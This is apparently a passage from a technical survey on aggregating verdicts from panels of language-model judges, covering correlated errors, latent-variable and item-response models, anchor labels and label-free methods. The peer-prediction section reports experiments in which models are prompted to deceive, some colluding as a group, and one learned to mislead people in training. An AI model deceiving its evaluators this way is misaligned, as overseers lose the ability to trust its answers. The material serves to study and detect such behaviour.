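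More elaborate ways of combining the verdicts barely helped. Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote on MNLI, and on AlphaNLI it recovered only 10.5% of the accuracy gap between a majority vote and what judges with independent errors would achieve. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items did no better. According to Kohli, no stable method recovered more than 11%. A method that weighted judges by the correlations between their errors recovered 21% on a fourth dataset, but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

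Language inference is a poor stand-in for grading hard problems. The labels are also debatable because people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' shared errors may come from reading an ambiguous item the same way. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Some items are harder for every judge, which would correlate their errors, but Kohli estimates that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explains only 7% to 14% of the MNLI shortfall.

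### Better judges can share more of their errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on 1,133 pairs of answers. The panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompts. More surprisingly, three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges on 400 pairs, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Each model alone was 91% to 93% accurate, and their majority vote was hardly better, at 93.3%.

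The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with the small models' errors. Combining six leading and five small models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.83, but the majority vote was only 91.5% accurate, worse than the vote of the three leading models. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel can have more independent judges and still give worse verdicts.

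A low measured correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the trusted labels so that judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears) were wrong together on some items. When the altered items made up 20% of the set, the measured effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority verdicts became less reliable. An average correlation can hide subgroups that fail together, so a panel should be checked for them.

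Correlated judges can also make a difference between two models look statistically significant when it isn't, because ten judges' votes on 100 pairs are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs from one benchmark category. In 28% of the samples, the difference was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once. The evaluator should calculate the standard error over items, however many judges grade each one.

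### Modelling the shared errors

Correlated judges like these can sometimes be combined in a way that removes an error they share. Suppose one judge's score is the quality of an answer plus a bonus for length, and another's is only the bonus. The second judge is useless alone, but subtracting its score from the first judge's leaves the quality. Kohli argues that no way of combining such judges can make up for their lack of independence, but the effective number describes a simple average, not other combinations like this one.

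In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to do something similar without labels. They assume that the scores reflect both quality and hidden *confounders*, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. They start from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how any two judges' scores are related after accounting for all the others. They then split this matrix into a sparse part, which captures direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which captures the few hidden factors that affect many of them.

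The simpler version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. The other version, CARE-Tensor, uses the sparse part to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups. It then estimates the hidden factors from how the groups' verdicts vary together, much as we estimated three judges' accuracies from their agreement in the earlier example.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. CARE-Tensor beat majority voting, simple averaging and Dawid–Skene on all six datasets that used classifications or preferences. On one preference dataset, PKU-BETTER, it was 77.9% accurate, compared with 70.1% for a majority vote and 55.1% for Dawid–Skene. CARE-SVD was less dependable, scoring 54.3% on another dataset where a majority vote scored 62.6%.

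CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction in error, given as 26.8% in the paper's abstract, is relative to a majority vote, which is an odd way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9%.

CARE can overrule a majority of judges that are wrong for the same reason. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67.4% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor lowered the acceptance rate less, from 55.8% to 37.1%.

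Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores. This assumption is the weak point when evaluating a very capable model. If most judges share a false belief about the model's hardest answers, that belief could cause more of the shared variation than quality does. When the assumption is doubtful, as it is here, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality.

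*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) represents the dependence between judges directly. An Ising model can include a term for each pair of judges that tend to agree whatever the truth is, so that their agreement counts for less. This addresses double-counting, but the method still has to infer the truth from the verdicts.

### Weighting judges when there are few items

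In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) addresses a different problem, the large amount of data that error tables need. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 cells, so five judges have 125 in total. With only 50 items in one of Ahn's tests, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations.

AGORA replaces the table with an item response model, a type of model from educational testing. It gives each answer a quality z on a continuous scale and assumes that a judge's chance of giving a rating of at least k is

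1 / (1 + exp(−(α · z − βₖ)))

The thresholds βₖ measure how strict the judge is at each rating, and the discrimination α measures how sharply its ratings rise with quality. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to α², so halving α cuts the weight to about a quarter. The method pulls α towards zero for judges whose ratings seem unrelated to everyone else's. On a five-point scale, the method needs only five numbers per judge.

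The table shows the rank correlation between a five-judge panel's combined scores and human ratings, averaged over random samples of 50 items.

| Dataset | Simple average | Dawid–Skene | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| Translation | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

These gains are modest, and on the full set of 1,600 summaries AGORA and Dawid–Skene were practically tied. The benefit is larger when some judges are very poor. As Ahn added up to eight judges that rated at random, the simple average's correlation on the summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. An evaluator can predict the benefit without labels by measuring how unevenly the judges agree with one another. For pass/fail verdicts, however, AGORA and Dawid–Skene both need two numbers per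 judge, so AGORA loses its main advantage.

AGORA also does not model dependence between judges. It gives more weight to judges whose ratings fit the panel's common pattern, so if several judges made the same mistakes, it would give them high weights and give a low weight to a better judge that disagreed with them.

### Calibrating weak judges with labels

If the evaluator has some trusted labels, the judges no longer need to be better than chance. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping weak judges and using the labels to learn how their verdicts relate to the correct answers. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes/no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts.

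The method first weights each judge by the logarithm of (right verdicts + 1)/(wrong verdicts + 1) on the labelled items. A judge with 80 right and 20 wrong gets a weight of 1.35, and one with 30 right and 70 wrong gets −0.83, which reverses its vote. The method then adds the weighted votes to get a probability for each item. A second step, *calibration*, adjusts these probabilities to match how often such verdicts are right.

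Li measures the results by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A perfect score is zero, and giving each of two answers a probability of 50% scores 0.69. On RewardBench 2, which asks judges to compare answers, using all 174 judges gave a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. On the original RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300.

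These losses look too low to trust. On a third benchmark, JudgeBench, the full panel picked the right answer only 73.9% of the time before calibration, but its calibrated loss was 0.016. Each wrong choice has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of choices were wrong. Rescaling the panel's probabilities should not normally remove nearly all of its errors. One possible explanation is that the data always coded the right answer the same way, so calibration could fit that coding instead of the judges' reliability.

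The results before calibration don't have this problem, and they favour choosing the best judges. On JudgeBench, the top three were right 80.3% of the time. The theory is right that an extra judge can't make the best possible prediction worse when its error rates, and how its errors relate to the other judges', are known exactly. When labels are limited, an evaluator should test both the full panel and the best few judges on labelled items that weren't used to set the weights.

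An evaluator with labels can also take a simpler approach, treating the panel's combined verdict as a single judge's and correcting it with PPI++. The correction stays valid however correlated the judges are, but the limit on how many labels a single judge can save applies to the panel too.

### When disagreement signals an error

A split vote is often a sign that the panel's verdict is wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested this on five benchmarks in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*. The table compares two risk scores, one that measures how evenly the vote was split and one from the paper's own method, SCUR. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong majority verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

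| Benchmark | Majority verdicts that were wrong | Split vote | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.794 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.732 |
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (following prompts) | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.632 |

On MMLU, the half of the items with the least disagreement had an error rate of 9.8%, less than half the overall rate. On the last benchmark, splits in the vote gave the evaluator almost no information, although each test there used only 40 items.

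SCUR adds three kinds of evidence to a vote count: how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses would predict, and how much the verdicts change when the answers are reordered or the rubric changes. In one Chatbot Arena example, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to such changes. On the three larger benchmarks, though, averaging the judges' stated probabilities and checking how close the result was to 50% worked nearly as well.

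Disagreement is informative when at least some judges can recognise the right answer. If they all share a confident false belief, they will agree, and their verdicts may stay the same when the prompt changes. Ba and colleagues report that SCUR was better than the other measures at finding errors when at least 80% of the judges agreed, but its estimate of risk is still based on the judges' behaviour.

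In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, judge C disagreed with A and B on exactly the 100 unusual correct answers. A majority vote or Dawid–Skene would mark all of those answers wrong, but sending the split votes to experts would recover them all. If C shared the other judges' belief, there would be no split votes to send. Experts should therefore also label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, with passes and fails sampled separately. If they find no errors in 100 unanimous fails, the error rate among such verdicts is probably below 3%.

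## Modelling judge ability and item difficulty together

The Dawid–Skene model uses the same set of error rates for a judge on every item. That is too coarse when a judge is weaker than the model under test only on some items. Suppose three judges with independent errors are each right 95% of the time on 800 easy items and 50% of the time on 200 hard ones. Each is right 86% of the time overall, so a model with one error rate per judge gives a two-to-one majority an 86% chance of being right. In fact, the majority is right in only 69% of split votes, because about 150 of the 264 split votes fall on hard items, where the majority is right half the time.

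Item response models avoid this by estimating the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each judge.

### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model dates from 1960 and is named after Georg Rasch. It puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters:

chance of a right verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

| Item difficulty | Judge with ability 1 | Judge with ability 3 |
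|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |

The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Software usually sets it by making the average ability or the average difficulty zero.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common extensions. One multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a *discrimination* parameter for each item, which controls how sharply the chance of a right verdict rises with ability. The other sets a minimum chance of a right verdict to account for guessing. With a minimum of 50%, the judge with ability 1 would be right 56% of the time on an item of difficulty 3.

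An examiner in a school test can use an answer key to see which responses are right, but an evaluator without trusted labels sees only the judges' pass or fail verdicts and can't tell which are correct. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) gives the lack of an answer key as the main limitation of using the Rasch model to combine labels from several people.

### GLAD and persuasive wrong answers

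Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues addressed this problem in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) with a model called GLAD, which estimates the true labels along with the labellers' expertise and the items' difficulty. It multiplies where the Rasch model subtracts:

chance of a right verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−expertise × easiness))

A judge with expertise 2 is right 98% of the time when easiness is 2, 73% when it is 0.5 and 52% when it is 0.05. Because easiness is always positive, a competent judge's accuracy falls towards 50% as items get harder, but never below it.

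In one of the paper's simulations, 50 labellers classified 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper reports 25 good labellers for every bad one, but this ratio is presumably reversed, because the good labellers were right at least 95% of the time and a majority of them would almost never be wrong.

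GLAD's 50% floor on accuracy makes sense if a judge guesses when it can't follow an answer. But when a judge mistakes a persuasive wrong answer for a sound one, it passes the answer instead of guessing. Its accuracy can then fall below 50%, as Qwen2.5-72B's did when it graded Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions.

Under GLAD, a pass from a competent judge can never count against an answer, but under the Rasch model it can. Suppose five judges have ability 1, and four of them pass an answer while the fifth fails it. Under Rasch, if the item's difficulty is −1, the vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by about 400. If the difficulty is 3, the vote divides those odds by about 400, because judges of this ability are usually wrong about such items.

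In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models assign one of five labels to students' short science answers that experts had already labelled. They then fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for how well each grader did on each question. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, the five graders with detailed results were right between 2.1% and 16.6% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

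This is partly circular, because an answer counted as hard if these same graders got it wrong. But the graders' mistakes on hard answers clustered on one label, "partially correct", which guessing would not produce. Difficulty estimates from one half of the graders also correlated at 0.79 with estimates from the other half. A cleaner test would use half of the graders to sort the answers by difficulty and then measure the accuracy of the other half.

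### Severity is not inability

Judges also differ in how readily they give high marks. The *many-facet Rasch model* separates this from the quality of the answer. For a judge that rates answers on a scale, it gives the odds of each rating k against the one below it:

log odds = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for rating k

Difficulty here means how hard it is to earn a high mark on a criterion such as clarity or factual accuracy. The model predicts which rating a judge gives, not whether that rating is right.

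In a pass/fail example, suppose right answers have quality 1, wrong ones have quality −1, and the criterion and threshold are both zero.

| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (severity −1) | 88% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Strict (severity 1) | 50% | 12% | 0.38 |

The two judges are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they differ in severity. An evaluator who knows each judge's severity can correct for it. No such correction works for a judge that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. The many-facet model has no parameter for this inability, because it assumes that every rater is equally sensitive to quality. A judge that rates at random shows up only as a poor fit to the model.

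*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, and found that judges can differ much more in severity than in accuracy. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Changing the model shifted accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average but leniency by 23.2. Pass rates can't differ by that much among judges this accurate, so the leniency figure presumably describes how their errors divide between undeserved passes and undeserved fails.

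In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the many-facet model to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from thousands of human raters, to put the models' severities on the human scale. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to call comments hateful less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

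One severity figure per model was not enough, however, because ratings in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the question order also made four of the models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful rating by 46%. An evaluator who corrects for severity should therefore estimate it separately for each criterion, using the same prompt as in the real evaluation.

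### Ranking models when judges differ in reliability

When judges compare two answers instead of grading one, evaluators often rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score and predicts the winner from the difference. It treats all judges alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a reliability parameter for each judge in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*:

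chance that the judge prefers model A = 1 / (1 + exp(−reliability × (score of A − score of B)))

In a test with eight judges, estimated reliability ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. When model A's score is one point higher than model B's, the most reliable judge prefers A 97% of the time and the least reliable judge prefers A 51% of the time, so the method gives the least reliable judge's votes almost no weight.

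Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the models' scores and the judges' reliabilities, apart from the choice of zero point and scale, as long as the models are not all equally good. They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, and derive confidence intervals. These proofs assume that the statistical model is correct and that the judges err independently. In simulations that met these assumptions, the 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored differences between judges did worse as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

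The results on real data are encouraging but less decisive. In comparisons of 20 chatbots from 2023, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matches its reputation at the time. However, its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and the interval around each score extended about 0.21 in either direction.

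In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference was the weighted method's own ranking from the full data, which gave weighting an advantage. The claim of narrower intervals may also be misleading, because the weighted chatbot scores covered a smaller range. As a share of each method's score range, the average interval was wider with weighting (20%) than without (14%).

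The method defines a judge's reliability as agreement with the ranking it has learned, which Xu and colleagues state is not a measure of objective correctness. This is the biggest limitation for evaluating a strong model because the method, like AGORA, can give a low weight to a better judge that disagrees with the rest. The method also gives each judge only one reliability for all questions, so it can't represent a judge that is excellent on easy questions and useless on hard ones.

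### Consistent judges can be wrong

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used an item response model to test whether a judge is consistent with itself. They gave each judge the same prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They fitted a *graded response model*, the type AGORA uses for a panel of judges. In their model, each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds, while the quality of an answer stays the same across versions.

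They calculated two figures for each judge. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same rating changes between versions of the prompt, and this change should be no more than 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7. None of the seven judges, all now outdated, met both standards on every criterion.

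The tasks that involved judging images had the highest marginal reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' ratings on them had almost no correlation with people's. The ratings were precise, but they apparently measured something other than what people meant by quality.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the opposite problem, that a perfect judge can look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had built the answers and so knew which points each one contained. The judge's verdicts on 180 answers scored 0.5223 on KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, and a judge that made no errors would have scored 0.5231.

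KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. If some answers contain nearly all the points and others hardly any, the verdicts on different points are correlated, and KR-20 is high. If all the answers are about equally good, the verdicts have little shared variation, and KR-20 is low. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied.

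Zhu makes the same criticism of the 0.7 threshold used by Choi and colleagues. Reliability of this kind is the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the error variance is 0.25, reliability is 0.8 when quality has a variance of 1, and 0.5 when it has a variance of 0.25. A very good model may give answers of nearly uniform quality, so a judge's reliability on them could fall below 0.7 even if its error variance stayed the same.

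The trusted labels were far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 points on the lists accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so the evaluator can see which points to rewrite.

Agreement between judges has the same weakness. In *Rating the Raters*, the models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, but their use of the five response levels did not follow the intended order, a problem that agreement alone would not have revealed.

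An evaluator cannot assume that judges struggle where people do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small open models gave to 1,600 news summaries. They then measured *residual hardness*, which is how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion fell from the fitted model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.15.

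With only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for residual hardness was still only 0.09. The language models had most trouble with factual consistency with the source article, where 75% of their ratings counted as hard, compared with 51% of people's. People had more trouble with coherence. Residual hardness measures surprising ratings, though, so if a summary misled every judge on every criterion, residual hardness would miss it and the fitted model would treat it as good.

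### What verdicts alone cannot identify

The last problem, which affects every model in this section, is that without trusted labels a hard wrong answer can produce the same pattern of verdicts as an easy correct one. Suppose all the judges have ability 1 and a wrong answer has difficulty 3. Each judge has a 12% chance of a right verdict, so it passes the answer 88% of the time. If a correct answer has difficulty −1, each judge has an 88% chance of a right verdict, so it also passes that answer 88% of the time. We can't tell the two items apart, however much data we collect from these judges.

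An item that fools every judge looks like an easy item with the opposite answer. If a model gives 940 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones fool the whole panel, an analysis without labels will put the model's accuracy at about 98%, although it is actually 94%.

A more able judge, with ability 3, would pass the wrong answer only 50% of the time and the correct one 98% of the time. But the evaluator has to work out which judge is more able from the same verdicts, and if the model under test is better than all the judges, its most persuasive errors may fool even the best one.

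As with Dawid–Skene, the verdicts can't rule out a solution in which every label is reversed. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this reversal by starting from the majority vote, which works if most of the majority's labels are right. Ahn, like Xu and colleagues, requires every judge's discrimination to be positive. These assumptions are reasonable for a panel as a whole, but they don't establish the correct label for any particular item.

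Wullschleger and colleagues tested how well the models work without the true labels, using six datasets labelled by people. On all but one dataset, estimates of the labellers' ability closely matched those from models given the true labels. Estimates of item difficulty were less accurate. The majority vote was right on 70% to 99% of the items in these datasets, but a panel of judges may do much worse on the hardest answers from a model more capable than they are.

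### Anchoring the scale with trusted labels

*Anchor items* are items with trusted labels that the evaluator holds fixed while the model estimates everything else. Whitehill and colleagues already allowed for this in GLAD by "clamping" the labels of images with known categories. The anchors show how often each judge is right, so a judge can no longer get a high ability estimate just by agreeing with the others.

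The anchors need to cover the whole range of difficulty. If they are all easy, the evaluator has to extrapolate the judge's accuracy on hard items along a curve that may have the wrong shape. The evaluator can sort the answers into difficulty bands before looking at any verdicts, for example by the share of other models that solve the question or, if there is no answer key, by how often strong models disagree about it. The table shows a possible design for 1,000 answers and 200 labels, with invented results for one judge.

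| Difficulty band | Answers | Anchors | Judge's verdict right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| Medium | 250 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Hard | 150 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Very hard | 100 | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The judge is right 85% of the time when the bands are weighted by size, but this average hides its failure on the last band. Its accuracy there has a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, which is worse than chance. A Rasch model could describe this judge, unlike GLAD.

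The evaluator should choose the anchors at random within each band, including the easy band, because a question that misleads every strong model will produce agreement and look easy. Each band should also contain both right and wrong answers. A persuasive wrong answer can be very hard to judge even when a right answer to the same question is easy to judge, so the statistical model needs separate difficulties for the two, or at least a severity term for each judge.

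Anchors can be used to estimate how common misleading items are in each band, but not to identify which unlabelled items are misleading. For the final score, it is safer to treat the fitted model's probability that each answer is correct as a judge's score and correct it with PPI++. The labels have to be weighted for the oversampling, and each anchor's probability has to come from a fit that left out that anchor's label. Under these conditions, a wrong item response model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

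### Checking the fit

The most useful check is to hide the labels of some anchors, fit the model to the rest, and compare the judge's predicted accuracy in each band with its actual accuracy. The evaluator can also estimate each judge's ability separately on the easy and hard anchors. If a judge's estimated ability is 2 on the easy anchors and −1 on the hard ones, a single ability value does not describe that judge.

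Two standard statistics, *infit* and *outfit*, average the squared gaps between verdicts and predictions, scaled so that a value near 1 is normal. Infit gives more weight to items near the judge's own level, while outfit is very sensitive to isolated surprises. If a judge with ability 3 gets an item of difficulty −1 wrong, that one verdict contributes about 55 to the outfit average. Such a verdict is worth reading, because the judge may have misread the question or the trusted label may be wrong.

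Other common checks test only whether the estimates are stable. In their study of short answers, Cong and colleagues simulated new data from their fitted model and refitted the model to those data. The recovered abilities correlated with the originals at 0.999, and the recovered difficulties at 0.90. This shows that the method works if the model is true, but does not test whether the model is true.

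Difficulty was harder to estimate because each answer had only 17 verdicts, while each grader had judged thousands of answers. An evaluator with five judges would have only five verdicts per answer. If all five judges get an item right, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity unless the model includes a prior that keeps it finite. With a panel that small, it is better to estimate one difficulty per band than one per item.

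## Estimating quality when no trusted labels exist

Anchor items only help if someone can label them, and sometimes nobody can. A research-level argument may take an expert months to check, and a forecast may concern an event years away. The evaluator then has to replace the labels with an assumption. Four kinds of method do this, but none directly measures a model's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer.

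| Method | Assumption that replaces the labels | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Honest, informative answers help to predict other models' answers | A ranking of models |
| Comparing solutions to easy items | How a model solves easy items reflects its ability on hard ones | An ability estimate on the scale of earlier models |
| Consistency checks | True answers obey known logical rules | Proof of some errors, and so an upper limit on accuracy |
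| Debate and critique | A weak judge can recognise a flaw once another model points it out | Verdicts with unknown error rates |

### Peer prediction

Researchers have used peer prediction to get honest answers from crowd workers when nobody could check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the *expert*, which can be much weaker, reads one answer and predicts another. The model whose answer the expert reads is the *source*, and the model whose answer it predicts is the *target*. The source earns

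score = log(probability of the target's answer after reading the source's answer) − log(probability of the target's answer before reading it)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 at first. If reading the source's answer raises this to 0.5, the source scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of models and every expert, without asking the experts which answer is correct, and then averages each model's scores as a source.

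The idea is that a model that has solved a tricky problem can often show where others will go wrong, so its answer helps the expert predict their answers. A poorly informed answer does little to help the expert predict a well-informed one.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are distributed. This means that no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Their own theorem allows beliefs to differ if they come from the same population and there are enough models and experts. With four possible answers and moderate limits on how much beliefs vary (I₀ + L₀ = 2 in the paper's notation), a 95% guarantee that lying gains at most 0.1 requires about 1,470 models and as many experts, far more than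 the experiments used.

Both theorems are about honesty, so a model can behave as they describe and still sincerely believe something false. They also apply only to models that try to maximise this score. Ordinary models don't, so Qiu and colleagues tested separately whether the method works on them.

In the main tests, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either an honest or a deceptive prompt and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 0.135 to 7 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the experts. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that an expert that can answer the question itself learns little from the source, so honest and misleading sources earn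 similar scores. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

The evidence on correctness is much weaker. The next table gives the correlation between the scores and whether the answers were right, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
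|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right/wrong label tend to be low, but the negative values mean that wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. The best ordinary judge also did better than the best expert. An evaluator therefore has to choose the expert carefully, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on tasks that have labels. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All the models are long outdated.

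The method can fail when several models deceive at once. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The copies had not coordinated their answers. Models that agreed on a false answer in advance would make one another much easier to predict.

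Errors that models share by accident can cause the same problem. Suppose most models give the same popular wrong answer to a question, and the expert gives that answer a 50% chance beforehand. If reading another wrong answer raises this to 80%, the source scores 0.47. If reading the correct answer lowers it to 40%, the source scores −0.22. A model more capable than its peers would lose points on the questions where it is better, unless its answer also showed the expert why the others would go wrong.

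*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler test, in which a critic model sees two answers, such as summaries, and decides whether they concern the same source document. The score is Youden's J, the rate at which the critic accepts genuine pairs minus the rate at which it accepts mismatched ones. When Robertson and Koyejo altered the answers to fool the evaluation, the method still ranked a faithful answer above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for ordinary judges. The method can fail if models add shared content that is useless to the reader, such as by repeating the document's title in every summary.

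*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) evaluates a model without other models by running it repeatedly. The model answers a question twice and scores −1 if the answers differ. If they match, it answers other random questions until it gives the same answer again, and its score is the number of these extra questions minus one. On yes/no questions where half the correct answers are yes, a model that is always right averages 1, and so does a model that is always wrong, because its answers distinguish the questions equally well. Robertson proves that the score measures how much information the answers carry about the questions, but does not test it on real models.

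### Comparing how models solve easy items

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so that their scores no longer differ much. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves such items can predict its ability on harder ones. The evaluator doesn't need to know the answers to the new model's hardest questions, but does need an answer key for the easy items and measured abilities for earlier models. The method has five steps:

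1. Take seven or eight models from the previous half-year whose abilities are already known from an item response model.
2. Select up to 100 items that the three best of these models all solved, and keep only correct solutions.
3. Show a judge, itself one of those three, two correct solutions to the same item and ask which came from the more capable model. Repeat with the order reversed.
4. Compare the earlier models with one another to find out how the log odds of winning rise with the difference in ability.
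5. Compare the new model with the earlier ones and use that relationship to estimate its ability.

For example, suppose the log odds of winning rise by 0.5 for each unit of ability, and the new model wins 60% of its comparisons with an earlier model of ability 1. The log odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which puts the new model 0.8 units higher, at 1.8. The final estimate is the average of such results over the earlier models and benchmarks, shifted slightly towards the earlier models' mean.

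An ability estimate gives an expected accuracy if the items' difficulties are known. Under the Rasch model, ability 1.8 implies 69% accuracy on items of difficulty 1. But difficulties usually come from models' scored answers, so this doesn't work for new questions without an answer key.

The study tested the method on 16 open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026, using harder items with known answers to measure their true abilities. The mean squared error was 0.26, which is 5.3 times lower than the baseline's 1.37. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every new model is as able as the average model from the previous half-year, although new models are usually better. A forecast based on release dates would have been a harder test.

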